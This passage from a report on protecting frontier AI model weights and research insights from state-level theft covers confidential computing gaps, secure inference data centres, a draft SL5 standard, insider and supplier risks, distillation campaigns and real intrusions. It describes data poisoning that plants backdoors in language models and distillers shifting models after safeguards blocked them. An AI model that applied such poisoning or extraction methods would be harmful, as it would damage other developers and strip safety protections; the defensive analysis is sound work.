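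Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the weights are unencrypted inside the protected environment. Their protection therefore depends on the approved software. If that software has a flaw that lets someone copy the weights, attestation will still succeed, because the flawed program is the one the company approved.

An intruder might also combine approved operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that current products have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible solution is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Another is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of those can leak data. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would mean more work for the AI company.

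The hardware has gaps too. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many companies use to run large models, memory isolation and code checking depend on the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. An attack that breaks the main processor's protection can therefore also expose the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that the makers of commercial products don't claim to stop physical attacks.

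That exclusion matters because in 2025 several university teams, using physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment, defeated the protection on widely used processors by interfering with the connection to memory. Some of the teams recovered attestation keys. A thief with such a key could make an unprotected machine look genuine and then request the weights from the key server. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote intruder than against someone who can open the server.

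This limitation is most serious for a company that rents its servers. If a European firm relies on encryption in use to protect its weights, the intelligence service of the country where the servers are may still be able to get into the building or pressure the operator. The firm would be safer with its own guarded servers, even if it used the same chips.

### Data centres built only to run models

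RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for buildings that protect trained models from the most capable states. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. RAND's designers start with what the centre has to do and leave out everything else, rather than adding security products to an ordinary data centre. They combine three methods.

One way to isolate model weights is strict partitioning, in which engineers divide the system into separate parts and tightly control what can pass between them. For instance, the part that receives prompts from users doesn't need to hold any weights, so someone who breaks into it still has to get past another barrier to reach the weights.

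Some of the links between parts are data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. An intruder can't reverse the flow with software because the hardware to send data backwards isn't there. However, a centre that answers questions needs both incoming and outgoing links. A diode on the outgoing link prevents an attacker from sending commands in through it, but weights could still leave through it, hidden among the answers. It therefore makes sense to combine diodes with an egress limit and checks on the output.

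RAND also calls for formal verification of the rules the parts use to communicate. Engineers write an exact description of what a component must do and prove mathematically that the design does it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only some inputs. The proofs are laborious, so they are practical only for small, simple components. Formal verification is probably the closest a small defender can come to finding every flaw, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. But a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the description or stop someone from tampering with the hardware.

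This protection makes the centre less useful. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the main constraints. A model in such a centre can't freely search the web or use online tools, and engineers can't quickly add a feature, install an update or replace a broken part. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

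If a company keeps one copy of a model in a secure inference centre but sells access to the same model from an ordinary data centre, a thief will go after the copy in the ordinary one. A secure centre therefore helps most with a model that the company doesn't offer to the public or hasn't released yet.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues try to protect training and research as well as inference. Their draft SL5 standard, version 0.1 from March 2026, contains 43 controls. It builds on the general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency, and adds requirements for AI companies. Eleven controls concern networks and communications, and nine concern the supply chain. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to put in place, so a company would need many others.

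There is a good argument for separate security rules for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes centres that train the most advanced models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because so much value is concentrated in one place. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft published in July, also examines these centres, using experience with supercomputers to identify threats and gaps.

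The design in the SL5 standard has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone is a private network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work there, and AI models can run experiments in confined environments. The inner zone, located within the outer one, consists of weight enclaves, which are small isolated networks for the machines that hold the most sensitive weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't use it for ad hoc experiments.

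Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave for the rest of the private network. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to prevent theft even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the intruder. To stay within the limit, a company can process results inside the enclave and send out only a summary. It can also leave out a model's intermediate reasoning, which is often much longer than the final answer. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the useful output, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company would need other controls if that stopped being true.

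Isolation from outside networks doesn't keep everything out. Stuxnet, for example, reached an isolated plant in Iran. The draft therefore also covers the buildings and machines. At least two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Metal shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must cut the power of such signals by a factor of ten billion.

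Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if companies begin the slowest work now:

- **Buildings.** Shielding, windowless walls and separate power systems should be part of the original construction. A company that chooses an ordinary building today may have to build another one later.
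- **Chips.** Manufacturers need years to develop new security features and must include them before the design goes to the factory. AI companies have to state their requirements while the chip is still being planned.
- **People.** The company has to vet the staff who will work near the weights and set up a programme to monitor them.

One important question the draft leaves open is whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state. The private network may cover several sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each connection, but weight enclaves can't have direct network links to one another. To move more data between enclaves than the limit allows, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive.

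Delivering two terabytes a day on a drive averages 185 megabits a second, faster than the fastest connection in the earlier table. But daily delivery is usually too slow for training one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates frequently, often every few seconds. Each update can be as large as the model, so an egress limit would restrict that traffic just as it restricts theft. Thiergart and colleagues mention training methods that exchange updates once a day by courier, but they call the idea speculative.

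They also don't yet know how low the egress limit should be, or whether chips with the right security features will arrive in time. Companies would certify their own buildings under the draft, and it is unclear how much assurance that would provide. Screening incoming data is also an unsolved problem. A state could plant harmful material in text that a company collects for training, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against a sophisticated attacker.

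### Why training is harder to isolate than inference

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." In 2026 it claimed that companies can build SL5 inference centres today with proven technologies. The two statements are fairly easy to reconcile because they differ in scope. The 2024 report covered the whole life of a model, including training, research and a public service on the internet. RAND concluded that standard products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The 2026 design covers only finished models, in special buildings with limited connections.

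The newer claim is also about what engineers could build. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so there is no record yet of such a centre resisting a state. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI developers doesn't reach SL5.

Most of what makes an inference centre defensible is missing in training:

| | Running a finished model | Training a new one |
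|---|---|---|
| Software | Can stay the same for months | Engineers change it constantly |
| Incoming data | Prompts, mostly short | Terabytes of text, code and images |
| Traffic between machines | Can stay within one small system | Huge, sometimes between sites |
| Changes to the weights | None | Continuous |
| People involved | A few operators | Many researchers and engineers |

The most important difference is probably whether the software is fixed. Engineers can verify a small program that hardly ever changes, but not one that researchers rewrite every day. Researchers also need to inspect a model to find out why training has gone wrong, and the more freely they can do that, the more easily an intruder with a researcher's account can copy the weights.

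A company that secures only inference may therefore gain little. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from the training cluster and a 20% chance of stealing them from the inference servers. If the two are independent, its overall chance is 36%. Securing the inference servers perfectly would lower that only to 20%, because the state could still steal the weights from the training cluster, possibly before they reached the inference servers.

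A company can make weights harder to steal during training without waiting for new chips or buildings. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, complete snapshots of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Fifty checkpoints of a two-terabyte model take up 100 terabytes, and a thief needs only a recent one. The company can delete most of them, keep the rest behind a hardware egress limit and require two people to approve any transfer out. Engineers could still change the training code, but an intruder using one of their accounts would have far fewer copies to steal and a much slower way to get them out.

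## Checking the routes that bypass the hardened asset

After making its weights hard to steal, a company should ask what an attacker can now get more cheaply by another route, and how well that would serve the same purpose. Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a model as good as the company's and values one at $200 million. The table gives each route's expected net value to the service, which is $200 million times the fraction of the aim the route would achieve, times its chance of success, minus its cost. All the figures are invented.

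| Route | Share of the aim served | Chance of success | Cost | Net value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights, before hardening | 100% | 60% | $20 million | $100 million |
| Copy the weights, after hardening | 100% | 10% | $20 million | $0 |
| Reach the weights through a supplier | 100% | 10% | $5 million | $15 million |
| Recruit an employee who knows the training methods | 50% | 40% | $5 million | $35 million |
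| Train a rival model on the public model's answers | 40% | 90% | $10 million | $62 million |

Direct theft is no longer worth attempting, but the value of the attacker's best option has fallen only from $100 million to $62 million. Further spending to protect the weights would achieve little until the company deals with the route in the last row. If the company hasn't released the model, outsiders can't train on its answers, and the attacker's best option is worth $35 million.

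The ranking also depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker that wants to delay the company gains nothing from imitating its model but might gain a lot by spoiling a training run. A large service can combine routes, for instance by using stolen training methods to get more out of copied answers.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, spent almost a year copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google had guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and software that monitored data leaving the network. An alarm also went off if someone used an employee's badge in one place and their login in another.

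Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This got past the monitoring software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and the department later raised the count to more than 1,000, or about three a day. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he stole more than 2,000 pages. Those pages would be only about six megabytes as plain text, so an egress limit designed to protect model weights would not have stopped him.

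Ding's first upload was on 21 May 2022, and Google discovered it 19 months later, around 29 December 2023. Google missed an earlier chance to find it at the start of that December, when it noticed him uploading more files. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the older uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The Wire China suggests that Google learned this from a tip.

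By then Ding had downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. Google had records of the uploads all along, so a rule requiring investigators to search an employee's full history after any suspicious transfer would probably have saved three weeks.

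In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge then sentenced him to just under a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

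The case is therefore weak evidence about what a state's agents can do. In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). It still went unnoticed for 19 months at one of the world's largest technology companies, so a trained agent might well have avoided detection for longer.

Vetting at hiring probably wouldn't have caught Ding, since he began stealing three years after he joined. When thieves are rare, even good vetting can flag far more innocent people than thieves. Suppose four of 2,000 employees would steal, and vetting catches half of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It would flag two thieves and about 40 innocent people. Such a flag is a reasonable basis for looking more closely at someone, but not for dismissing them. Rejecting everyone with ties to China would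 shut out many able researchers and still miss an American who took a bribe.

Access limits reduce how much each person can take. Ding's job was to write software for GPUs, the AI chips that Google buys, but two of the four original charges concerned designs for TPUs, the chips that Google develops itself. Prosecutors described the secrets as restricted to staff whose work involved them. Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open a good part of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Stricter limits would probably have kept some of the designs from him, but such limits can't stop people from taking what they need for their own work.

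A company can give each reader a slightly different version of a sensitive document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. It can also require staff to take holidays and rotate duties, since irregularities often surface when someone else does the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both measures at the level meant to stop ordinary state operations.

### Suppliers

If a company buys from 50 suppliers and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be seriously breached that year. If only five of them can affect the company's weights or code, the chance of a serious breach at one of those five is about 10%. Cutting the number of suppliers with access is therefore usually a better first step than sending all 50 a security questionnaire.

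| Supplier | What an attacker gains | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and firmware | Control underneath the operating system | Inspect samples, and use different makers for neighbouring layers | Nobody can fully inspect a modern chip |
| Cloud hosts | Physical access to servers | Keep the most valuable weights on its own guarded machines | It needs its own buildings and staff |
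| Contractors and online services | Documents, messages and login tokens | Share only what each one needs, and make logins expire quickly | Some contractors need sensitive material |
| Software packages | Code that runs inside the network | Fix the version in use, and test updates on isolated machines | A fixed version goes without security patches until staff approve them |

The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought attackers at every level could tamper with software packages, because so much AI development uses open-source code that outsiders maintain. They rated tampering with hardware as much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, who lack access to factories or deliveries. States have that access, so a company facing a state attacker should worry about both kinds of tampering.

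A breach of one software vendor can expose many of its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a provider of online software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Even a company that isn't worth attacking by itself can lose data when its vendor is breached.

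States use suppliers to reach particular people. Anthropic also describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that compromised at least three companies running guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The group redirected guests' connections and used fake prompts to deliver malware, and was especially interested in people connected with Ukraine. An AI researcher at a conference hotel could face the same attack, and hardening the data centre would not protect a secret stored on the researcher's laptop.

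### Algorithmic insights

A company can ban copies of its weights from laptops, but not its insights, because researchers need those for their daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, most of which also apply to weights. The six they added for insights include coaxing information out of staff in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

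A hacker took this kind of information from OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and stolen details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. According to the newspaper, executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person without a state's resources stole details of a leading company's research discussions. Perfectly isolating the model weights would not have prevented the theft.

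Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each grade of attacker. Each adds protections to those for model weights at the corresponding level.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring software on the most important machines | Little |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Little |
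| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated networks, encryption between compartments, travel rules, soundproof rooms | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience and even before keeping systems running |

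These levels depend mainly on compartments, which divide the company's knowledge so that few people have all of it. Suppose a company has ten important insights and a foreign service wants them all. The service needs to recruit only one researcher if everyone knows all ten, but at least five if each knows two, and each additional approach risks exposure. But researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so strict compartments could slow the company's research more than they slow the theft.

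Compartments can also leak through AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show users information they aren't allowed to see. A company can avoid this by limiting the assistant to each user's own permissions, though this makes it less useful for work that crosses teams.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the higher ones. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential against a state.

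A competitor can also legally hire a researcher. A confidentiality agreement may stop the researcher from bringing documents, but it can hardly erase their sense of which ideas are worth trying. A company can realistically only delay the spread of such insights. It can keep a few of the most durable ones within small teams, pay those people well enough to stay, and expect the rest to spread within months.

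### Distillation

In a distillation attack, a company trains its own model on outputs taken from a rival's model without permission. The company doesn't need to break in, because the rival sells the outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this since at least late 2024. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

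The accused companies reportedly hide their identities by spreading requests across cloud providers, resellers and proxy services called transfer stations. Anthropic describes networks of fake accounts that use false identities, stolen cards and stolen access keys. Anthropic's counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
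|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The figure of 151 million is for Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions. Some of the exchanges may also not have become training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek, for example, allegedly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

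The agencies' account has a weakness too. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. DeepSeek denied part of the wider accusation in 2025, telling reviewers for Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-generated text.

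Independent research has found mixed results for distillation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters, but they had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. But in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a capable open model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Distillation seems to work best when the student model is already strong and the teacher model's reasoning is visible, which would explain why the alleged campaigns tried so hard to obtain that reasoning.

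Compared with stealing the weights, distillation leaves out a good deal:

- **The model itself.** The copier still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, compared with the $5.6 million it reported for one final training run.
- **Most of the training methods.** Answers show what a model can do but reveal much less about how the company built it.
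- **Unreleased and restricted models.** Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the public can't use.
- **Safeguards.** The refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude don't carry over to the copy. That hardly bothers the copier, but it makes the copy more dangerous to everyone else.

Distillation also reduces what a thief gains by taking the weights. If distillation provides 40% of the value of a $200 million model, stealing the weights adds only $120 million. This may be enough to make a risky break-in unattractive when the model is public, but a thief can't distil an unreleased model, which is another reason to harden unreleased weights first.

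The three agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, subtly changing the answers those accounts receive, and sharing information between companies. Changing answers could harm honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 900 distillers and 990 honest customers, so more than half of those receiving worse answers would be honest. Asking flagged users to prove their identity, which Anthropic sometimes does, is fairer because they can clear themselves.

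Sharing information matters because distillers can switch suppliers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic had protected Fable, but the attacker could still turn to other models, so a company's defence against distillation depends partly on what other companies do.

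### Sabotage

An attacker may prefer to sabotage a model rather than copy it. A country without enough chips to use stolen weights can still gain time by delaying a rival, and some strategists see the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Egress limits don't help against sabotage, because an attacker can change a few lines of training code by moving only a few kilobytes into the network.

The saboteur may not even need to enter the network, since anyone can publish web pages that might end up in a model's training data. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when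 a prompt contained a certain phrase, and today's leading models are much larger, so a more harmful attack might be harder.

The damage depends mostly on how long the sabotage goes unnoticed. Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day. If an intruder crashes it, engineers notice at once, restore a recent checkpoint and lose perhaps a day. But if the intruder makes the model learn slightly worse and nobody notices for 30 days, the company loses $60 million and a month's lead. A patient service would therefore choose small faults that resemble the accidental ones common in large training runs.

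Protection against sabotage can conflict with protection against theft. Deleting old checkpoints leaves fewer copies to steal, but engineers need a clean one to return to if training is sabotaged. If a company saves 50 checkpoints over 100 days and keeps every tenth, it has five copies to guard and might have to repeat up to 20 extra days of training after finding a fault. A reasonable compromise is to keep those five behind the same egress limit as the live weights, but with different administrators.

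A separate team can look for hidden changes in the training process by rerunning small parts of it on other machines and comparing the results, allowing for slight differences in how chips round numbers. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the team checks 100 at random, which adds about 1% to the total computation. If a saboteur altered 5% of the segments, the team has a 99% chance of checking at least one of them, but that chance falls to about 10% if only 0.1% were altered.

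Rerunning a segment doesn't reveal poisoned data, because the second run uses the same documents and reaches the same result. To find it, the company needs a record of where each document came from and who approved it. If engineers discover a bad source, they can then identify everything that came from it, and either retrain from a checkpoint saved before that data was used or test the finished model for the behaviour the attacker meant to plant.

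## How strong defenders have fared against state intruders

Much of the arithmetic so far uses probabilities that nobody has measured. Real intrusions show which defences failed and what the attacker took, although they can't supply those probabilities. The cases below involve defenders with large budgets or long experience, and we judge each by the four tests: preventing the theft, delaying it, making it too costly or risky, and limiting what the intruder gains. Nearly all the defenders failed to prevent the theft, though several did better on the other tests.

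### Microsoft in 2023 and 2024

In May and June 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, all of them Microsoft customers. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

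When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digitally signed pass that opens the account. Anyone with the signing key can make these tokens. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, let tokens signed with this key open corporate and government mailboxes too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, which makes this an especially clear example of a common-mode failure.

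Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, two years before the attack. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a large outage. They had no alarm to warn them that an old key still worked. The board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

The State Department, one of the victims, had paid for Microsoft's most detailed logs and had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. It noticed something odd on 15 June, two days after the earliest access it later reported to the FBI. The Commerce Department, another victim, didn't have those logs. It learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the group first got into its data, and couldn't look back at what had happened. Both departments faced the same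 attacker using the same key, so the logs and the people reading them probably account for much of the difference. State's analysts also deserve some credit for persistence, since the alert had given false alarms before and this activity could have passed for normal.

The defence still came too late by most of the tests. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing. Delay is of little use when the information is needed within days. The risk of exposure had more effect. Microsoft believes the group attacked few targets partly to avoid detection, although the key could have opened far more. An earlier disruption of the group's servers had also forced it to use simpler ones, which investigators could identify more easily. The group went back to phishing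 almost immediately after Microsoft cancelled the key.

Nobody has explained how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still had no answer nine months later. It knew that the group had entered its corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer at a company it had bought, but it found no direct evidence linking the two intrusions and lacked the logs to settle the matter. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping records of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and cancelled it in 2023, so it would have had to keep about nine years of records. The three years suggested earlier for important logs would therefore be too short for a company's master keys.

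A few months later, a Russian state group called Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by a much simpler method. From late November 2023, it tried a few passwords on many accounts until one worked. The account was an old one used for testing, and it lacked multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity (Microsoft, 2024). Its permissions still let the group read a very small share of the company's corporate mailboxes. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024).

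After Microsoft detected the intrusion, the group used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, according to a Microsoft update quoted by Security Affairs. Microsoft had found no evidence that the group compromised the systems the company runs for customers. The separation between corporate email and customer systems may have limited the damage, but the intruder gained much more than the first report suggested.

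Both attacks relied on things that Microsoft had neglected. They are therefore weak evidence of what a state can do to a company that has dealt with its old keys and test accounts, but they strongly suggest that a company can have a huge security budget and still leave this work undone. A company with 100 security staff and ten systems might do it better than Microsoft, which has over a billion customers and decades of old software. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who was a member of the board, credits Microsoft with significant efforts since then to clear up old technology.

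### Long stays in American networks

MITRE, the American research organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, disclosed in April 2024 that a state intruder had broken into one of its research networks. The intruder exploited two zero-days in an Ivanti VPN appliance and got past multifactor authentication by hijacking open sessions. It then used an administrator's account to reach the virtualisation servers, where it installed BRICKSTORM, the backdoor described earlier.

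By MITRE's account, the intrusion began on 31 December 2023, and staff noticed it about three months later, in April. They had followed advice from Ivanti and the government to upgrade and harden the appliance, but by the time they did, the intruder had moved on to other machines. MITRE found no sign that the intruder had reached its main corporate network or partners' systems. Keeping the research network separate probably limited the theft.

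The telecoms companies that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon attacked did worse. By December 2024 the White House had counted nine American victims. The group took many people's call records, the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and information about court-ordered wiretaps. It stayed in one network for more than three years, according to Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved.

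Salt Typhoon did this largely with stolen passwords and flaws that were already public. In a joint advisory in August 2025, American and allied agencies reported that they had not seen the campaign use any zero-days. A White House official said that a single administrator account at one company controlled more than 100,000 routers. These companies failed all four tests, and the attacker didn't need to use its most valuable tools against them.

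A third campaign was carried out by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies reported that it had kept access to some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. They believe its purpose, unlike that of the earlier campaigns, was to prepare to disrupt services in a crisis. The group mostly used real accounts and tools already on the machines, which gave monitoring software little to detect.

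Five years is far longer than the earlier race model predicts. With a median detection time of 122 days, only about one intruder in 32,000 would last that long. The model may describe typical espionage reasonably well, but a company can't rely on it to rule out a very quiet intruder. Many of Volt Typhoon's targets, though, were ordinary utilities with small security teams, so the campaign is weaker evidence about strong defenders. No public report links the campaign to a major outage. Defenders will have limited Volt Typhoon's gains only if they remove it before a crisis.

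### Intelligence agencies that lost their own secrets

Expertise and money have not been enough to protect American intelligence agencies from theft. The NSA and the CIA have both lost large collections of secrets.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied documents from the NSA and gave some of them to journalists. A congressional committee later put the number he took at about 1.5 million. He was already in Hong Kong when the first articles appeared. The NSA neither prevented nor delayed the loss, and the risk of criminal charges and exile, both of which he went on to face, didn't deter him.

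The CIA's loss is closer in size to a theft of model weights. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA report, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, found that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data in 2016, and possibly as much as 34 terabytes. The larger figure equals 17 copies of a two-terabyte model. Staff on the network shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives.

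The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks published the material. According to the internal report, the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. The public still doesn't know who was behind the group or how the tools got out. In 2017 other attackers used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of destructive software that spread around the world. The loss was worse than if someone had only copied the tools, because publication gave them to everyone and they stopped working for the NSA once people installed patches.

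Snowden and Schulte already worked inside the agencies, so defences against foreign hackers were irrelevant. Ordinary controls such as blocked drives, separate administrator accounts and a second person's approval for large copies might have stopped them. RAND's higher security levels for model weights include most of these controls. An AI company could therefore protect its weights better than the CIA protected its tools, on a far smaller budget.

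### Google after the Aurora attack

Google is a better example of recovery. In 2009 attackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google reported that the attackers stole intellectual property and gained access to some Gmail accounts. They looked for the source code that handled logins, the engineers who worked on it and the places where companies kept their signing keys. Google has since linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, so Google and Microsoft may have faced some of the same people 14 years apart.

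The Cyber Safety Review Board describes how Google rebuilt its login systems afterwards:

- It gives most login tokens a unique number and records them in a database, so a forged token has no matching record.
- It replaces signing keys automatically where possible, and shortened the life of the tokens it can't record.
- It requires a hardware device as the second proof of identity.
- It stopped trusting machines merely because they are on the company network, an approach called zero trust.

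The database of issued tokens would have caught the kind of forgery that Storm-0558 used against Microsoft. A thief could still have stolen a key, but any service that checked the database would have rejected tokens forged with it. The check limits what an intruder gains from a successful theft, and like other software checks, it works equally well however many hackers the adversary has.

Some Google tokens still have no record in the database, and this kind of check doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's login system. Google's rebuilding also didn't prevent Ding's theft, because he used his own account. No comparable state theft from Google has become public since 2010, which is encouraging but far from proof that none has happened. Google failed to prevent the 2009 attack but has probably made it much harder to repeat.

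### Ukraine at war

Ukraine's defenders have faced Russian military hackers for more than a decade. Attacks cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later. In April 2022 Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, tried again. It had got into a regional power company by February and set malicious software to switch off substations on the evening of 8 April. Ukraine's national response team and the Slovak security company ESET found the software and stopped the planned attack.

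The intruder had been inside for at least five weeks, but the defenders found it before it could complete the further step needed to cut the power. Sandworm tried again that October and this time caused a power cut, during a wave of missile strikes, according to Mandiant. The April defence had delayed that outcome by about six months, which is valuable in a war.

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers attacked Viasat, an American company whose satellite network served Ukraine's military and many other customers. They got into the network's management system through a misconfigured VPN appliance and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems executed the commands because they were ordinary ones that the system was designed to send.

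In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. Ukraine's security service said the intruders had been in the network since at least May. That gave the company seven months to find them, during the second year of a war in which it was an obvious target. The attack benefited Russia considerably, although Kyivstar restored service within about a week.

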